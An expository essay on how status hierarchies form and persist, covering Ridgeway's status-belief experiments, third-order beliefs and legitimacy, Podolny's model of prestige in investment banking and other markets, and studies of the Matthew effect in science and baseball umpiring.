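In *How Do Status Beliefs Develop?*, Ridgeway, Boyle and colleagues (1998) invented a difference between people so that nobody would already have an opinion about it. They asked participants to choose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky and told them that their choices revealed their "response style". Each participant then worked with a partner of the same sex who had the other style and was paid a different amount. Both men and women formed status beliefs that favoured the better-paid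 person's style. The low-paid participants accepted these beliefs too, although simple favouritism would have led them to prefer their own style.

The low-paid participants seem to have had little to gain from a belief that put them at a disadvantage, but a second experiment suggested that the hierarchy within the pair put pressure on them to accept it. Ridgeway (2018) describes one form of this pressure in *Understanding the Nature of Status Inequality*. In an experiment she ran with Sandra Nakagawa, a lower-status member of a team disagreed with a higher-status member and either gave way or held out. Higher-status participants thought better of the member who gave way. This effect was almost as strong when the member deferred to a third person as when the member deferred to them, so they were not just returning a favour. Ridgeway concludes that they were upholding a shared rule that people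 should defer to whoever seems more useful to the group. People therefore gain some approval by accepting their low rank and lose some by resisting it.

Ridgeway and Erickson (2000), in *Creating and spreading status beliefs*, removed the difference in pay and gave participants either more or less influence than a partner with the other style. Participants still formed status beliefs about the styles. People who held these beliefs could also teach them to a partner by treating the partner accordingly. In a second experiment, participants who only watched other people gain or lose influence also acquired the beliefs. Any lasting advantage in influence could therefore create a ranking, whether or not it comes from money.

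Ridgeway and Correll (2006), in *Consensus and the Creation of Status Beliefs*, found that participants formed strong status beliefs when everyone present seemed to accept the hierarchy, but much weaker ones when someone challenged it even slightly.

Status beliefs form quickly. In experiments that Ridgeway and her colleagues reported in 2009, men and women formed equally strong beliefs after only two encounters. Men acted strongly on the new beliefs in their next encounters but women did not, possibly because women face greater social risks when they claim an uncertain advantage. When the status distinction was already established, women were as likely as men to treat someone unequally.

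Status beliefs probably form more slowly outside the laboratory. Participants knew almost nothing about each other except their response style, so they had little else to explain why one person had more influence. A northerner and a southerner at a meeting would also differ in age, accent and experience, and the others there might attribute influence to any of these. The experiments show that encounters can create a status belief, but not how many historical rankings began that way.

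### Borrowed status

Berger and Fişek published a different theory in 2006, in which status beliefs can arise without people meeting. A nominal characteristic gains status when people learn that it goes together with something they already value. Berger and others had illustrated the idea in 1972 with an office bathroom key, which becomes a mark of rank if the company issues it only to executives, but not if everyone has one. The 2006 theory applies this to categories of people. As a category gains status, people also begin to expect general competence from its members, and it then works like any other diffuse status characteristic.

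Walker and colleagues ran the first tests, with 101 women aged 18 to 20. They used the same choice of paintings to classify each woman as an "S2" and her partner as a "Q2", or the reverse. Some participants heard that, among eight earlier people who had worked on a puzzle about surviving on the Moon, the S2s had done very well and the Q2s very poorly. Others heard that S2s in general were more likely to earn advanced degrees, enter prestigious jobs, do well at several kinds of problem and receive high salaries. All of them then judged black and white rectangles in the standard experiment. The table gives P(s), the share of disagreements in which a participant kept her own answer.

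| What participants heard | S2 participants | Q2 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of eight earlier people | 0.729 | 0.558 |
| General facts about education, jobs and pay | 0.684 | 0.557 |

S2 participants were harder to influence, by 17 percentage points in one comparison and 13 in the other. Walker and colleagues also report that the theory's predictions fitted the four results very closely, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because they estimated the baseline m and the slope q from the same data. The model predicts only two different values, one for S2s and one for Q2s, and two adjustable constants can match any two values. The close fit therefore shows only that the two kinds of information had about the same effect.

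The participants could also have been drawing an ordinary inference, since hearing that S2s are good at arithmetic and Sudoku gives some reason to expect more of them at another puzzle. But they also rated S2s higher in status and more like leaders, which counts against this explanation. The explanation fits Ridgeway's experiments less well, because her participants formed their beliefs from who had influence, not from reports of who had scored well.

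For a new ranking to matter outside the setting that produced it, people must also apply it to new partners and new tasks. Bianchi and Walker (2026), in *Constructing Stability*, tested this with 100 white women students after using the Moon puzzle to teach them to value S2s. Each student did two tasks, the rectangles and a test of guessing word meanings, with a different partner for each. The table averages the results across the two task orders.

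| Participant | P(s), first task | P(s), second task |
|---|---|---|
| S2 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Q2 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The ranking carried over, but the gap narrowed from 29 points to 18. Almost all of the change came from Q2 participants, who became more willing to keep their own answers. Five participants who did the rectangles first said in interviews that they thought they were much better at language than at spatial tasks. Bianchi and Walker suggest that the participants' beliefs about what women are good at may have partly offset the new ranking.

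The effect on the first task was also unusually strong, with a slope of 0.40, almost twice the steepest among the 28 experiments that Thye and Kalkhoff collected. Participants saw their partners on video, which tends to produce steeper slopes. The whole experiment took place in one session, so it does not show whether participants would still have looked up to S2s a week later.

Berger and Fişek think their theory and Ridgeway's describe different processes that can both occur. Ridgeway's explains how a belief spreads through a population, which theirs does not attempt. Theirs explains how people can rank a category whose members they have never met. Walker and colleagues suggest immigration as an example. Where immigrants have less schooling, lower-paid work and less prestigious jobs on average, people may come to attach lower status to the word "immigrant" than to "native", including natives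 who know no immigrants.

### What most people think

Walker and colleagues asked participants to rate S2s and Q2s according to what "most people" think and what "I personally" think. The table shows how much higher participants rated S2s than Q2s, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Quality | "Most people" | "I personally" |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| Leadership | 2.45 | 1.18 |
| Competence | 1.73 | 0.45 |
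| Knowledge | 2.13 | 0.58 |

The participants' own opinions differed much less than the opinions they attributed to the public. The attributed opinions cannot have been accurate, because S2s were an invented category that most people had never heard of. Participants had formed these beliefs about public opinion within a few minutes.

A first-order belief is what someone personally thinks, for example that a woman would make the better police chief. A second-order belief is what someone thinks another person believes. A third-order belief is what someone thinks most people believe, whether or not that someone agrees. According to AcaWiki's *Consensus and the creation of status beliefs*, Ridgeway and Correll treat a status belief as a kind of social reputation, so second- and third-order beliefs are central to it.

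Walker and colleagues suggest that the gap between the columns may reflect participants' reluctance to admit that they looked down on Q2s. Alternatively, participants may have held the belief less strongly than they thought others did. Their behaviour suggests that they held it to some degree, because the partner in the standard experiment never sees the final choice. A participant who changes her answer therefore cannot be doing so to please her partner, though she may want to please the experimenter.

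Many real decisions do have an audience. A manager needs colleagues to accept a new recruit, and an investor needs other investors to want the same shares. Earlier explanations of why high-status people receive more than their performance deserves mostly assumed that evaluators use status to guess at quality. In 2017 Correll, Ridgeway, Ezra Zuckerman and others argued that status can also guide evaluators who have no doubts about quality, because it helps them guess what others will accept. Their argument has five steps:

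1. The success of the decision depends partly on how other people react to it.
2. The evaluator cannot see what those people privately think, and has to estimate it.
3. Status beliefs are common knowledge, so the evaluator takes them as the best guide to what most people think.
4. The evaluator therefore expects the higher-status option to win approval more easily.
5. If this advantage outweighs the evaluator's own preference, the evaluator chooses the higher-status option.

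Ridgeway gives the example of choosing a police chief. The person deciding may think the woman is as good as the man or slightly better, and still pick the man because he is easier to "sell". Suppose a mayor values the woman's appointment at 10 and the man's at 9 if the town accepts it, and either at nothing if the town does not. She thinks the town has a 95% chance of accepting the man and an 80% chance of accepting the woman. Appointing the man is then worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, and appointing the woman 0.80 × 10 = 8.00. She would appoint the woman only if she put the woman's chance of acceptance above 85.5%.

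The residents may all agree with the mayor that the woman is better. If each of them assumes that the others prefer a man, they will behave as the mayor feared, and her choice will look to them like further proof that people prefer men.

The three experiments by Correll and her colleagues support this argument. Participants favoured the higher-status option even when its status did nothing to settle which option was better, when the status belief was illegitimate, and when nobody involved in the decision personally preferred that option. A taste for one group cannot explain the last result, because nobody preferred the higher-status option, and statistical discrimination cannot explain it, because participants were not using status to make up for missing information about quality. The experiments show that third-order beliefs are enough to produce a status advantage, but not how often this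 happens in hiring or promotion, where evaluators usually also have some private bias and some real uncertainty.

The argument resembles the older idea that employers discriminate to please prejudiced customers, but here employers only need to believe that their customers are prejudiced. That belief can be out of date. In Schaerer and colleagues' analysis of hiring experiments, both scientists and members of the public overestimated how much bias against women remained. An employer who made the same mistake might reject a woman to please customers who would have welcomed her.

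The theory also complicates the use of accountability as a remedy for double standards. Foschi and Clemons Doerer found that evaluators relied less on a double standard when they expected to account for their judgements. But if evaluators care mainly about approval, accountability should make them rely on it more whenever they assume that the audience holds conventional views. Both effects are possible, because having to explain how the evidence supports a decision makes evaluators focus on the evidence, while having to win a vote makes them focus on the voters. An organisation that wants fairer decisions would therefore do better to ask evaluators to explain their decisions than to make them seek approval.

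### When people will not take orders

Whether someone can give orders also depends partly on beliefs about what others accept. People need only believe that an adviser is probably right to take advice, but obeying an order can mean acting without being persuaded, and people are more willing to do that when they think the person giving the order is entitled to give it. Researchers in the expectation states programme call a hierarchy legitimate when its members treat it as right and proper.

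Status characteristics affect legitimacy because people join a group with expectations about who usually holds high positions. When the group's most influential member is the sort of person they expect to see in charge, they readily show that member respect. Others see this, notice that nobody objects, and infer that the group accepts the ranking. Bianchi and Walker describe this as validation. After that, even a member with private doubts may disapprove of anyone who challenges the leader. When the most influential member is not the expected sort of person, others may take that member's advice without showing respect, and the ranking stays open to question.

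In 1994 Ridgeway, Cathryn Johnson and David Diekema tested this in groups of men and groups of women. They compared leaders who had equal influence over the group but different status outside it. When the leaders went beyond persuasion and gave orders, group members complied more with those who had higher outside status. Competence cannot easily explain this, because the groups had found both kinds of leader equally persuasive. The standard experiment would not detect the difference, since P(s) measures only whether someone accepts a partner's opinion.

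Judgements of a person's worth can therefore differ from judgements of their competence. Colleagues may consider the woman who heads their engineering team its best engineer and always follow her technical advice, but still resent her when she sets a deadline. Better evidence of her ability would not end this resentment, because they do not doubt her ability.

Someone who demands more deference than others think justified can lose standing altogether. Ridgeway cites a study of MBA students in which those who claimed more status than their teammates thought they had earned were isolated and disliked. In her own earlier experiment, groups turned against a member who tried to dominate them without showing competence. A low-status leader should run this risk sooner, because others think she is entitled to less deference. However, the Black women in Livingston, Rosette and Washington's experiment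 lost no status by leading forcefully.

### What weakens a status belief

If the third-order account is right, private doubt does little to weaken a hierarchy. If everyone in an office thinks that women are as capable as men but assumes that the others disagree, persuading them one by one changes nothing. They need to learn what the others think, which they can do when people openly dispute the status belief. This fits Ridgeway and Correll's finding that slight challenges were enough to weaken new status beliefs.

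People can also disagree with a ranking without undermining it. In American surveys on the standing of occupations, highly educated white men and women largely agree with one another. Less advantaged groups agree less among themselves and share no alternative ranking, so the privileged groups' view is easily mistaken for what most people think.

Performance that contradicts a status belief challenges it more directly. In 1983 Meredith Pugh and Ralph Wahrman asked what it would take for women to have as much influence as men in mixed-sex pairs. Men's advantage disappeared only when the women had shown they were better than the men, not just equally good, at a related task.

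In the combining model, if Anna and Mark learn that both of them are good at the task, each gains a positive path with two links, while their gender continues to count. Anna's expectation is then 0.632 − 0.183 = +0.449 and Mark's is +0.699, so his advantage falls from 0.365 to 0.250. To draw level, she has to be better than Mark at something, because equal ability raises his expectation too.

Anna's gains may not last when she moves to a new partner. She keeps what she learned about herself, but the new partner has not seen her succeed. In 1984 Barry Markovsky, LeRoy Smith and Berger found that the effects of such an intervention carried over to a new partner but were weaker. Even a lasting effect would apply only to Anna. Mark may conclude that she is an exception and go on expecting little of other women.

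Berger and Fişek's theory suggests that beliefs about a category can be changed. If links to successful people can raise a category's status, links to unsuccessful people should lower it, and a low-status category should rise as its successful members become visible. Walker and colleagues propose showing people immigrants in respected leadership positions, but neither they nor Bianchi and Walker tested whether new information can undo a ranking.

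The sociologist Elizabeth Cohen, who worked on inequality in classrooms, made the most sustained attempt to use the theory in practice. In an experiment published in 1972, Cohen and Susan Roper tried to change the tendency of white boys to dominate Black boys in mixed groups. They taught Black boys to build a radio and had them teach white boys to do the same, so that both saw the Black boys as the experts. The boys then played a game together. Cohen and Roper concluded that white dominance would persist unless the preparation changed the expectations of both groups. The theory predicts this because influence depends on what each side expects of the other, so raising the Black boys' confidence would not be enough if the white boys still discounted what they said.

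Cohen later worked with Rachel Lotan on methods that teachers could use every day. In one, the teacher explains that a group task needs many different abilities, and that no one has all of them but everyone has some. In the other, the teacher watches for a low-status child to do something well, praises it publicly and specifically, and tells the group why it matters for the task. The explanation weakens the assumption that good readers will be good at everything. The praise links a particular child directly to success, and because the teacher gives it in front of the class, each child also learns that the others have heard it.

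In 1995 Cohen and Lotan reported results from 13 elementary school classrooms. Where teachers used these methods more often, low-status children participated more in group work, and high-status children participated as much as before. Teachers chose how often to use the methods, so some of the difference may reflect more skilled teachers or easier classes. The result also covers only how much children participated. It does not show whether classmates followed their suggestions or what the children thought of one another outside the classroom.

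## Podolny on prestige as a signal of quality in markets

Berger and Fişek argued that a category of people can gain status from its links with people who are already successful. In the early 1990s, Joel Podolny had made a similar argument about firms. He argued that buyers who cannot judge a product before they pay for it rely on the standing of the firm that sells it, and that this standing depends partly on whom the firm does business with.

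In *Markets, Hierarchies, and Status Orders*, Podolny (1993) develops the idea that prestige signals quality from the sociologist Peter Blau's observations in the 1950s of sixteen auditors in a federal bureau, who checked whether firms were obeying two laws. Their supervisor had forbidden them to ask one another for help, but they averaged about five contacts an hour with colleagues, many of them about work. An auditor with a hard case judged the worth of a colleague's advice by the colleague's standing. Auditors of middling or low standing kept novel ideas to themselves, because the group would have ignored or ridiculed them. Podolny thought that people in markets face the same uncertainty about quality and also use standing to judge it.

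### Perceived and actual quality

Podolny's *A Status-Based Model of Market Competition* (1992; full article 1993) defines a producer's market status as how much better people in the market perceive its product to be than its competitors' products. The model assumes that buyers cannot observe quality before a transaction, that they treat status as a sign of quality, and that a producer's relations with others affect both who will deal with it and how people judge its work.

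The definition makes perceived quality a sign of quality, but it is not circular, because the market as a whole holds the perception and a single buyer relies on it. A company treasurer choosing a bank may know little about any bank's work, but she knows which banks other treasurers respect and takes their opinion as evidence. Her choice then becomes evidence for the next treasurer, although she has learned nothing new about the bank.

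Podolny describes the link between status and quality as loose, partly because opinions lag behind changes in quality. In *Why the Best Firms Charge Less*, Cantillan (2026) reports Podolny's example of the American car market in the 1970s. Japanese cars had improved dramatically, but most American buyers did not consider them, and so could not discover the improvement, until the oil embargo disrupted their habits.

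The link between a producer's quality and its status is also loose because people judge a producer by its partners and customers. A bank that works for famous companies looks better than one that does identical work for obscure companies, and it looks worse if it takes on doubtful clients. Chance weakens the link further, since news of an improvement reaches only some buyers. Buyers also infer status from prices, clients and awards, which are unreliable signs, and this weakens the link too.

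### Reputation, signals and status

Suppose a small bank has handled 30 bond issues for local water companies without a mistake. It has an excellent reputation, which is a record of past conduct that people use to predict future conduct. It may still have low status because its clients are obscure and the leading banks never invite it to work with them. Good work is enough to build a reputation, but status also depends on whom other firms choose to work with.

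Podolny borrowed the idea of a signal from the economist Michael Spence. In Spence's theory, a signal is something that takes money or effort to obtain, and that better people or firms obtain more easily. A degree can signal a productive worker even if the course teaches nothing useful for the job, as long as productive people find it easier to graduate. Podolny argues that status is a signal in this sense because firms with good products gain it more easily. But a firm cannot simply decide to have status, as a worker can decide to take a degree. In Spence's equilibrium, people who have the signal turn out on average to be as good as others expected. Podolny does not assume that markets reach equilibrium, so buyers who judge by status can be wrong for a long time.

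Some later researchers think Podolny made status too much like reputation. *The importance of status in markets* (2012) counts more than 160 articles that followed his, and objects that defining status as a signal of quality removes it from the social system in which people rank positions by esteem. Status and reputation also seem to have different effects. *Getting What You Need*, a study of NBA basketball teams, argues that players' reputations matter more than their status for how well a team plays, but less for how much money it makes.

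### How prestige lowers costs

A respected firm can often charge more for its name, and Podolny argues that it also spends less than a rival to produce a good of the same quality. Cantillan lists four savings: the firm needs less advertising to persuade buyers, lenders offer it better terms, talented employees accept lower pay to work somewhere prestigious, and partners put less effort into checking its promises, which lowers transaction costs.

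Investment banking shows how prestige can lower transaction costs. When a company issues bonds, an investment bank buys them and resells them to investors at a slightly higher price. The lead bank usually shares the work with a syndicate of at least ten or twenty others, each of which must decide whether the company is sound and whether investors want its bonds. The head of a middle-sized bank explained that when Goldman Sachs or Salomon Brothers invited the bank to join, almost no investigation was needed and "you just say yes". If a less prestigious firm called, the bank would check more and be less likely to join.

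Suppose a company wants to issue $100 million of bonds, and the work would cost a prestigious bank $450,000 and an equally competent but less prestigious one $530,000. The prestigious bank can charge $525,000 and make a $75,000 profit. Its rival would lose $5,000 at that price.

Podolny argues that the prestigious bank's cost advantage does not let it take over the whole market, because the advantage depends on other people believing that the bank is selective. Suppose the bank leads 50 issues a year for large companies and could earn another $1.2 million by accepting 20 doubtful clients. If those clients damaged its standing enough to add $30,000 to the cost of each of the original 50 issues, it would lose $1.5 million, more than it gained. The result depends on how much each low-status client damages the bank's standing and on whether others can see the connection.

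Less prestigious firms cannot easily move up either, because each step costs them more. The ranking is therefore stable, and each firm does best by staying roughly where it is. Podolny's *Status Signals* (2005) uses the same reasoning to explain why elite jewellers were reluctant to sell turquoise despite strong demand, and why leading investment bankers for years avoided junk bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively likely to default, despite the potential profits. A firm's status can also differ by role. Among the rich, Wal-Mart has low status as a place to shop but high status as a place to invest. Park and Podolny's *The Competitive Dynamics of Status and Niche Width* (2000) studied American investment banking from 1920 to 1949 and argued that the benefit of extra status depends on how wide a range of the market a firm serves.

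### The test on investment banks

Podolny tested the model on 2,782 issues of investment-grade corporate bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, from 1982 to 1987. To measure status independently of prices, he gave each bank a score based on "tombstones", the advertisements in the financial press that announce an issue and name the banks behind it. A tombstone lists banks in brackets of descending prestige, and bankers care intensely about their place. In 1987 ten banks pulled out of a $2.4 billion offering because they would have appeared below 13 regional and minority-owned firms. Major changes in the brackets were very rare over any five-year period.

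He then compared the scores with the spread, the difference between what the bank pays for the bonds and what investors pay, as a percentage of the price. He allowed for the size of the deal, the bond's rating, whether the client had used the bank before, whether banks had competed for the deal and whether the bonds were convertible into shares. Each additional unit of status went with a spread 0.080 percentage points lower, a difference that chance would rarely produce. First Boston, which ranked second, scored about 1.03 units higher than Kidder Peabody, which ranked fourteenth. By this estimate, First Boston could undercut Kidder Peabody by about 0.08 percentage points, or $82,000 on a $100 million issue. That is about eight times the one basis point (0.01 percentage points) that bankers used to say a client's loyalty was worth.

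Podolny chose to test his theory in a market where prestige had little room to matter, because investors could learn a lot about each bond from its rating and clients would change banks for a slightly better price. But he measured prices and inferred the cost savings from them. Prestigious banks also tend to be large, and may have lower costs for that reason alone. The controls Cantillan lists describe the deal and the client, so they do not rule this out.

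*The Cost of Status* argues that firms bidding for business also compete for social standing, and may give up profit to gain or keep it. This suggests another explanation for low spreads: a leading bank might charge little to get its name at the top of the tombstone, even if its costs are no lower than other banks'. Distinguishing the two explanations would require data on profits as well as spreads, because at the same price a bank with lower costs should earn more from a deal than one that is giving up profit for prestige.

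### When prestige raises the price

People usually associate prestige with high prices, and the model allows for that too. The most that a prestigious firm can charge without losing the customer is

highest price = rival's cost + θ × (difference in status)

where θ is the extra amount the customer will pay for each unit of status. In the bond example, the rival's cost is $530,000. If the client cares only about price, θ is zero and the prestigious bank must charge slightly less than $530,000. If the client would pay $60,000 more per unit, and the banks are one unit apart, it can charge up to $590,000.

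The prestigious bank makes money either way because its own cost is $450,000. A prestigious firm uses its lower costs to charge less and win business when customers refuse to pay for a name, but it charges more when they value the name itself or take it as assurance of quality they cannot check. A high-status firm may therefore charge low prices, and price alone is weak evidence of how much better its product is.

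Wine illustrates the second situation. Harvard Gazette's *Who's hot, who's not?* (2003) reports Podolny's finding that, in 1990s California, half the wine carrying the Napa name, the most prestigious in the region, came from wineries outside Napa. These wineries bought Napa grapes to gain status and, they hoped, a higher price. But buyers would not pay more for quality unless they already thought the winery used the finest grapes. A low-status winery then has little reason to buy better grapes, so its wine stays worse and its low status comes to look justified.

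### Judging firms by their partners

Prestige also affects which firms work together. Podolny (1994), in *Market Uncertainty and the Social Character of Economic Exchange*, argued that the more uncertain organisations are about a market, the more they deal with past partners and with partners of similar status. He found support for both predictions in the relationships between investment banks in two markets, investment-grade bonds and the riskier bonds below that grade.

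A bank returns to an old partner because it knows how that partner behaves. It prefers a partner of equal rank because others are watching, and sharing a deal with an obscure bank would raise that bank's standing and lower its own. *Investment-Banking Relationships*, which covers 1933 to 2007, found that companies issuing securities came to rely less on their past relationship with a bank and more on the number and quality of the bank's connections with other banks.

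Young firms with no record provide a clearer case. Stuart, Hoang and Hybels (1999), in *Interorganizational Endorsements And The Performance Of Entrepreneurial Ventures*, studied biotechnology companies backed by venture capital. Those with prominent alliance partners and corporate investors went public sooner and at higher valuations than those without. According to Chicago Booth's *Building a Name*, the sample contained 301 firms, and the researchers collected data on more than 30,000 patents.

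The effect shrank as firms aged. Invitron was less than three years old when it went public, and the chemical company Monsanto owned a stake in it. The researchers' estimates imply that this connection raised its market value by 91%. Cytogen had a similarly respected investor, American Cyanamid, but the estimated gain was less than 1%. Cytogen was already six years old, so investors could judge it by what it had done.

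Prominent partners may have given the young firms practical help, since a large drug company knows how to get a medicine through regulation and has staff to sell it. That help alone does not explain why the benefit almost disappeared for Cytogen, because a firm with products close to the market might need it more. Ordinary inference is harder to rule out. Monsanto had presumably examined Invitron before investing, so outsiders could reasonably treat its stake as information about the science. Stuart and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to a transfer of status, but investors who believed that Monsanto had examined the firm carefully would behave in much the same way.

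Some connections give little information of that kind. The biotechnology firm Gilead Sciences attracted attention because Intel's chairman, a former US defence secretary and a former US secretary of state sat on its board. Their standing came from computing and politics, so investors who took it as a sign of good medical research were generalising much as the bomber crews did when they deferred to pilots about a picture.

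### Two kinds of uncertainty

Prestige is more useful in some uncertain markets than in others. Podolny (2001), in *Networks as the pipes and prisms of the market*, distinguishes altercentric uncertainty, which is buyers' uncertainty about the quality of a product, from egocentric uncertainty, which is producers' uncertainty about which opportunities to pursue and how to turn their resources into something people want. The distinction also informs *Status Signals*. The table gives an example of each combination.

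| | Buyers can judge quality | Buyers struggle to judge quality |
|---|---|---|
| Producers know what to do | Wholesale vegetables | Roof repairs |
| Producers do not know what to do | A vaccine that must pass large trials | An unproven treatment from a new biotechnology firm |

High status helps a roofer because homeowners cannot easily inspect the work. It does not help a laboratory discover a vaccine, which takes information from many different sources. The laboratory is more likely to get that information if its contacts do not know one another. Sociologists call the gaps between such contacts structural holes. Podolny expected the value of structural holes to rise with producers' uncertainty, and the value of status to rise with buyers' uncertainty but fall with producers'. Status and structural holes are hard to combine, because a firm protects its status by being selective about its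 contacts but gathers varied information by being open to many.

He tested this on venture capital firms, which face more uncertainty about what to do when they invest in a company early than when they invest later. Firms with more structural holes in their networks moved towards early-stage investments, and firms with higher status moved towards later ones. This evidence is indirect because it shows which investments firms chose, not how much they gained from them. Wealthy, established firms might also prefer safer investments for reasons unrelated to status.

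### Podolny and Berger compared

Lynn and Podolny (2011), in *Status*, identify four common patterns: people treat status as a sign of quality, status affects the rewards they receive, people rely on it more when quality is uncertain, and status arises from relations of exchange. Berger's juries and bomber crews fit the first two patterns easily. His theory differs most from the fourth, because a pilot's advantage came from his rank, not his choice of associates.

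| | Berger | Podolny |
|---|---|---|
| Who has status | A person, relative to a partner | A producer, usually a firm, relative to its competitors |
| Where it comes from | Categories that people already rank, such as gender or education | Past quality, and ties to partners and customers |
| Role of uncertainty | Status counts unless something shows it to be irrelevant | Status counts more when quality is harder to see |
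| How it reinforces itself | More chances to speak, more praise and more deference | Lower costs, higher revenue and better partners |
| What limits it | Evidence of ability, or a task at which the category is expected to do worse | The damage from dealing with low-status customers |

Both theories describe a cycle in which an early advantage produces evidence that seems to justify it. Podolny's version is a case of the Matthew effect, the tendency of those already recognised to receive more credit for equal work. Ruth, on the hospital committee, gains influence because her colleagues and Daniel believe she is more able, whereas a bank can gain business through its lower costs even if its competitors think it is no better than they are.

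The theories overlap when a person is identified by an institution's name. In Moore's experiment, students deferred slightly more to a partner from Stanford than to one from a high school. Berger would attribute this to the partner's greater education, while Podolny could attribute it to the partner's link to a prestigious organisation. Comparing equally educated people from different universities would still not distinguish the two explanations, because Berger's theory can treat a university's rank as a characteristic of the person.

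### Where the theories conflict

The first obstacle to merging Podolny's theory with Berger's is that they define status differently. For Berger, status leads people to expect competence. Ridgeway, in *Status*, similarly describes status as a ranking that makes people or objects seem more competent or of higher quality than they otherwise would. Podolny defines market status as perceived quality itself. If researchers used his definition in Berger's theory, the claim that status raises perceived competence would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it.

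Berger's and Podolny's theories also differ on how a low-status partner affects someone's status. In Berger's theory, a sergeant working with an airman has an expectation advantage and becomes harder to influence. In Podolny's, a leading bank that works with an obscure one loses standing. Both can be right, because Berger's experiments measured influence between two partners, while Podolny was concerned with how outsiders judge them. The same partner raises one kind of status and lowers the other, so a single score cannot represent both.

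Status can also affect prices when there is no quality to guess at. In *Status in Markets*, Ball, Eckel and colleagues (2001) created a laboratory market in which many different prices would have balanced supply and demand. They assigned status by trivia quiz score in one version and at random in another. Prices moved in favour of the higher-status side in both. Status had nothing to do with the goods, so a signal of product quality does not explain this result. Deference explains it better, although Berger's theory does not strictly cover bargaining, because bargainers are not trying to reach a correct answer together.

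Podolny's theory and Berger's combining model conflict most sharply over whether status matters less once quality is proven. Podolny expects status to lose its value as quality becomes visible, and the estimates for Invitron and Cytogen fit that pattern. In Berger's model, Anna's gender counts against her as much after she has proved her skill at estimating as it did before.

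## Separating status from quality

To find out whether status matters less once people can see quality, researchers have to measure the two separately. This is difficult because high-status people and firms may also be better. A famous scientist's papers attract more citations than an unknown scientist's, but the famous scientist's papers may deserve more, and good papers may be what made the scientist famous. Researchers usually control for signs of quality, such as past publications. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, point out that these controls work worst when quality is hard to judge, which is also when status should matter most. If insiders struggle to judge quality, an outside researcher will struggle more, and may mistake the effect of ability that the controls missed for an effect of status.

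### The Matthew effect

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. The laureates repeatedly said that eminent scientists get too much credit, and unknown scientists too little, for comparable contributions. This happened mainly when a famous and an obscure scientist wrote a paper together or made the same discovery independently. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have are given more and those who have not will lose even what they have. Early in one physicist's career, famous colleagues got the credit for ideas he had also worked out, and later he got credit for other people's.

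Merton thought the laureates credible because they were describing an injustice that benefited them. But interviews cannot show that the contributions really were comparable. Well-known people could receive more for any of three reasons:

- **Status changes how people judge work.** Two equal papers get different credit because of who wrote them. This is the Matthew effect as Merton defined it.
- **Status changes the work itself.** Recognition brings money, equipment and able students, so the scientist's next paper really is better.
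- **Status is a fair guess about quality.** Good scientists tend to become well known, so a reader who is short of time does well to start with familiar names.

All three can be true at once. To isolate the Matthew effect, researchers need to keep the work the same and change only what evaluators know about its author.

### The same work under different names

Merton tells a story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh, whose name had somehow come off a manuscript. A committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

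In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested how an author's prominence affects peer review, using a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and his former doctoral student Sabiou Inoua. Smith had more than 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, according to *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*. The researchers emailed about 3,300 academics, asking them to review the paper for a real journal. More of them agreed when they saw Smith's name. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

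Differences in ability or resources cannot explain this gap of 42 percentage points, because everyone assessed the same paper. The anonymous version also shows that Smith's fame helped the paper and Inoua's obscurity harmed it. However, the experiment covers only one paper and one pair of authors, and the two names differ in more than fame. Some reviewers may have guessed the authors' ethnic origins from their names, as recruiters do.

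In *Seeing Stars*, Kim and King (2014) studied a setting where they could measure quality directly. When a baseball batter doesn't swing at a pitch, an umpire must decide at once whether it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate. A pitch inside the zone should be called a strike, which helps the pitcher, and one outside it a ball, which helps the batter. Since 2007, cameras in every Major League ballpark have recorded where each pitch crossed the plate.

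Kim and King compared the cameras' records with the umpires' decisions on 756,848 pitches from the 2008 and 2009 seasons. They measured a pitcher's status by how often fans, players and managers had chosen him for the annual All-Star Game. The table gives the error rates that their model predicts for otherwise average pitches.

| Umpire's mistake | Pitcher never an All-Star | Pitcher an All-Star five times |
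|---|---|---|
| Calls a strike when the pitch missed the zone | 12.8% | 14.9% |
| Calls a ball when the pitch was in the zone | 18.9% | 17.2% |

Both differences favour the star by only about two percentage points, but the umpires had strong reasons to be accurate, since the league was using the same cameras to monitor them. Stars with a poor record of controlling where their pitches went gained little or nothing from their status, which fits the idea that umpires see what they expect to see.

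Star pitchers might also be better at throwing pitches that look like strikes. Kim and King controlled for general pitch type and for the catcher's skill at making pitches look good, and the advantage remained. They did not control in detail for how each pitch moved, so deception could still explain some of the advantage.

### Attention and uncertainty

A famous name can also get more people to read a piece of work. Merton cites research showing that a chemist reads only about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals. He therefore thought the Matthew effect could be unfair to individuals and still useful to science, because it draws attention to new findings.

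Simcoe and Waguespack studied this at the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers develop the internet's technical standards. It received about 80 proposals a week, averaging 23 pages, and announced each one by email with a list of authors. From 1999, clerical staff sometimes replaced some of the names with "et al." when they were busy. Anyone who opened the proposal could still see all the names.

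The researchers analysed 3,719 proposals that individuals submitted between 2000 and 2003. They counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired one of the organisation's working groups, a role similar to editing a journal. Their estimates imply that the organisation published the following shares of proposals.

| Authors | Names in the email | Names hidden | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one working group chair | 15.5% | 3.9% | 11.6 points |
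| No chair | 5.5% | 0.5% | 5.0 points |

Proposals without a chair also did 5.0 points worse when names were missing, probably because staff used "et al." most in the rush before meetings, when every proposal got less attention. Chairs' proposals fell by 11.6 points, and Simcoe and Waguespack attribute the 6.6-point difference to hiding a prominent name. That difference is about two-thirds of the 10-point advantage chairs had when the email named them. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), puts the share at up to three-quarters.

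The estimate depends on only 127 proposals in which a chair's name was hidden. When the researchers also accounted for how many documents each author had already published there, hiding a chair's name no longer had a separate effect, but hiding a much-published author's name did. Readers may therefore have responded to an author's record rather than to rank.

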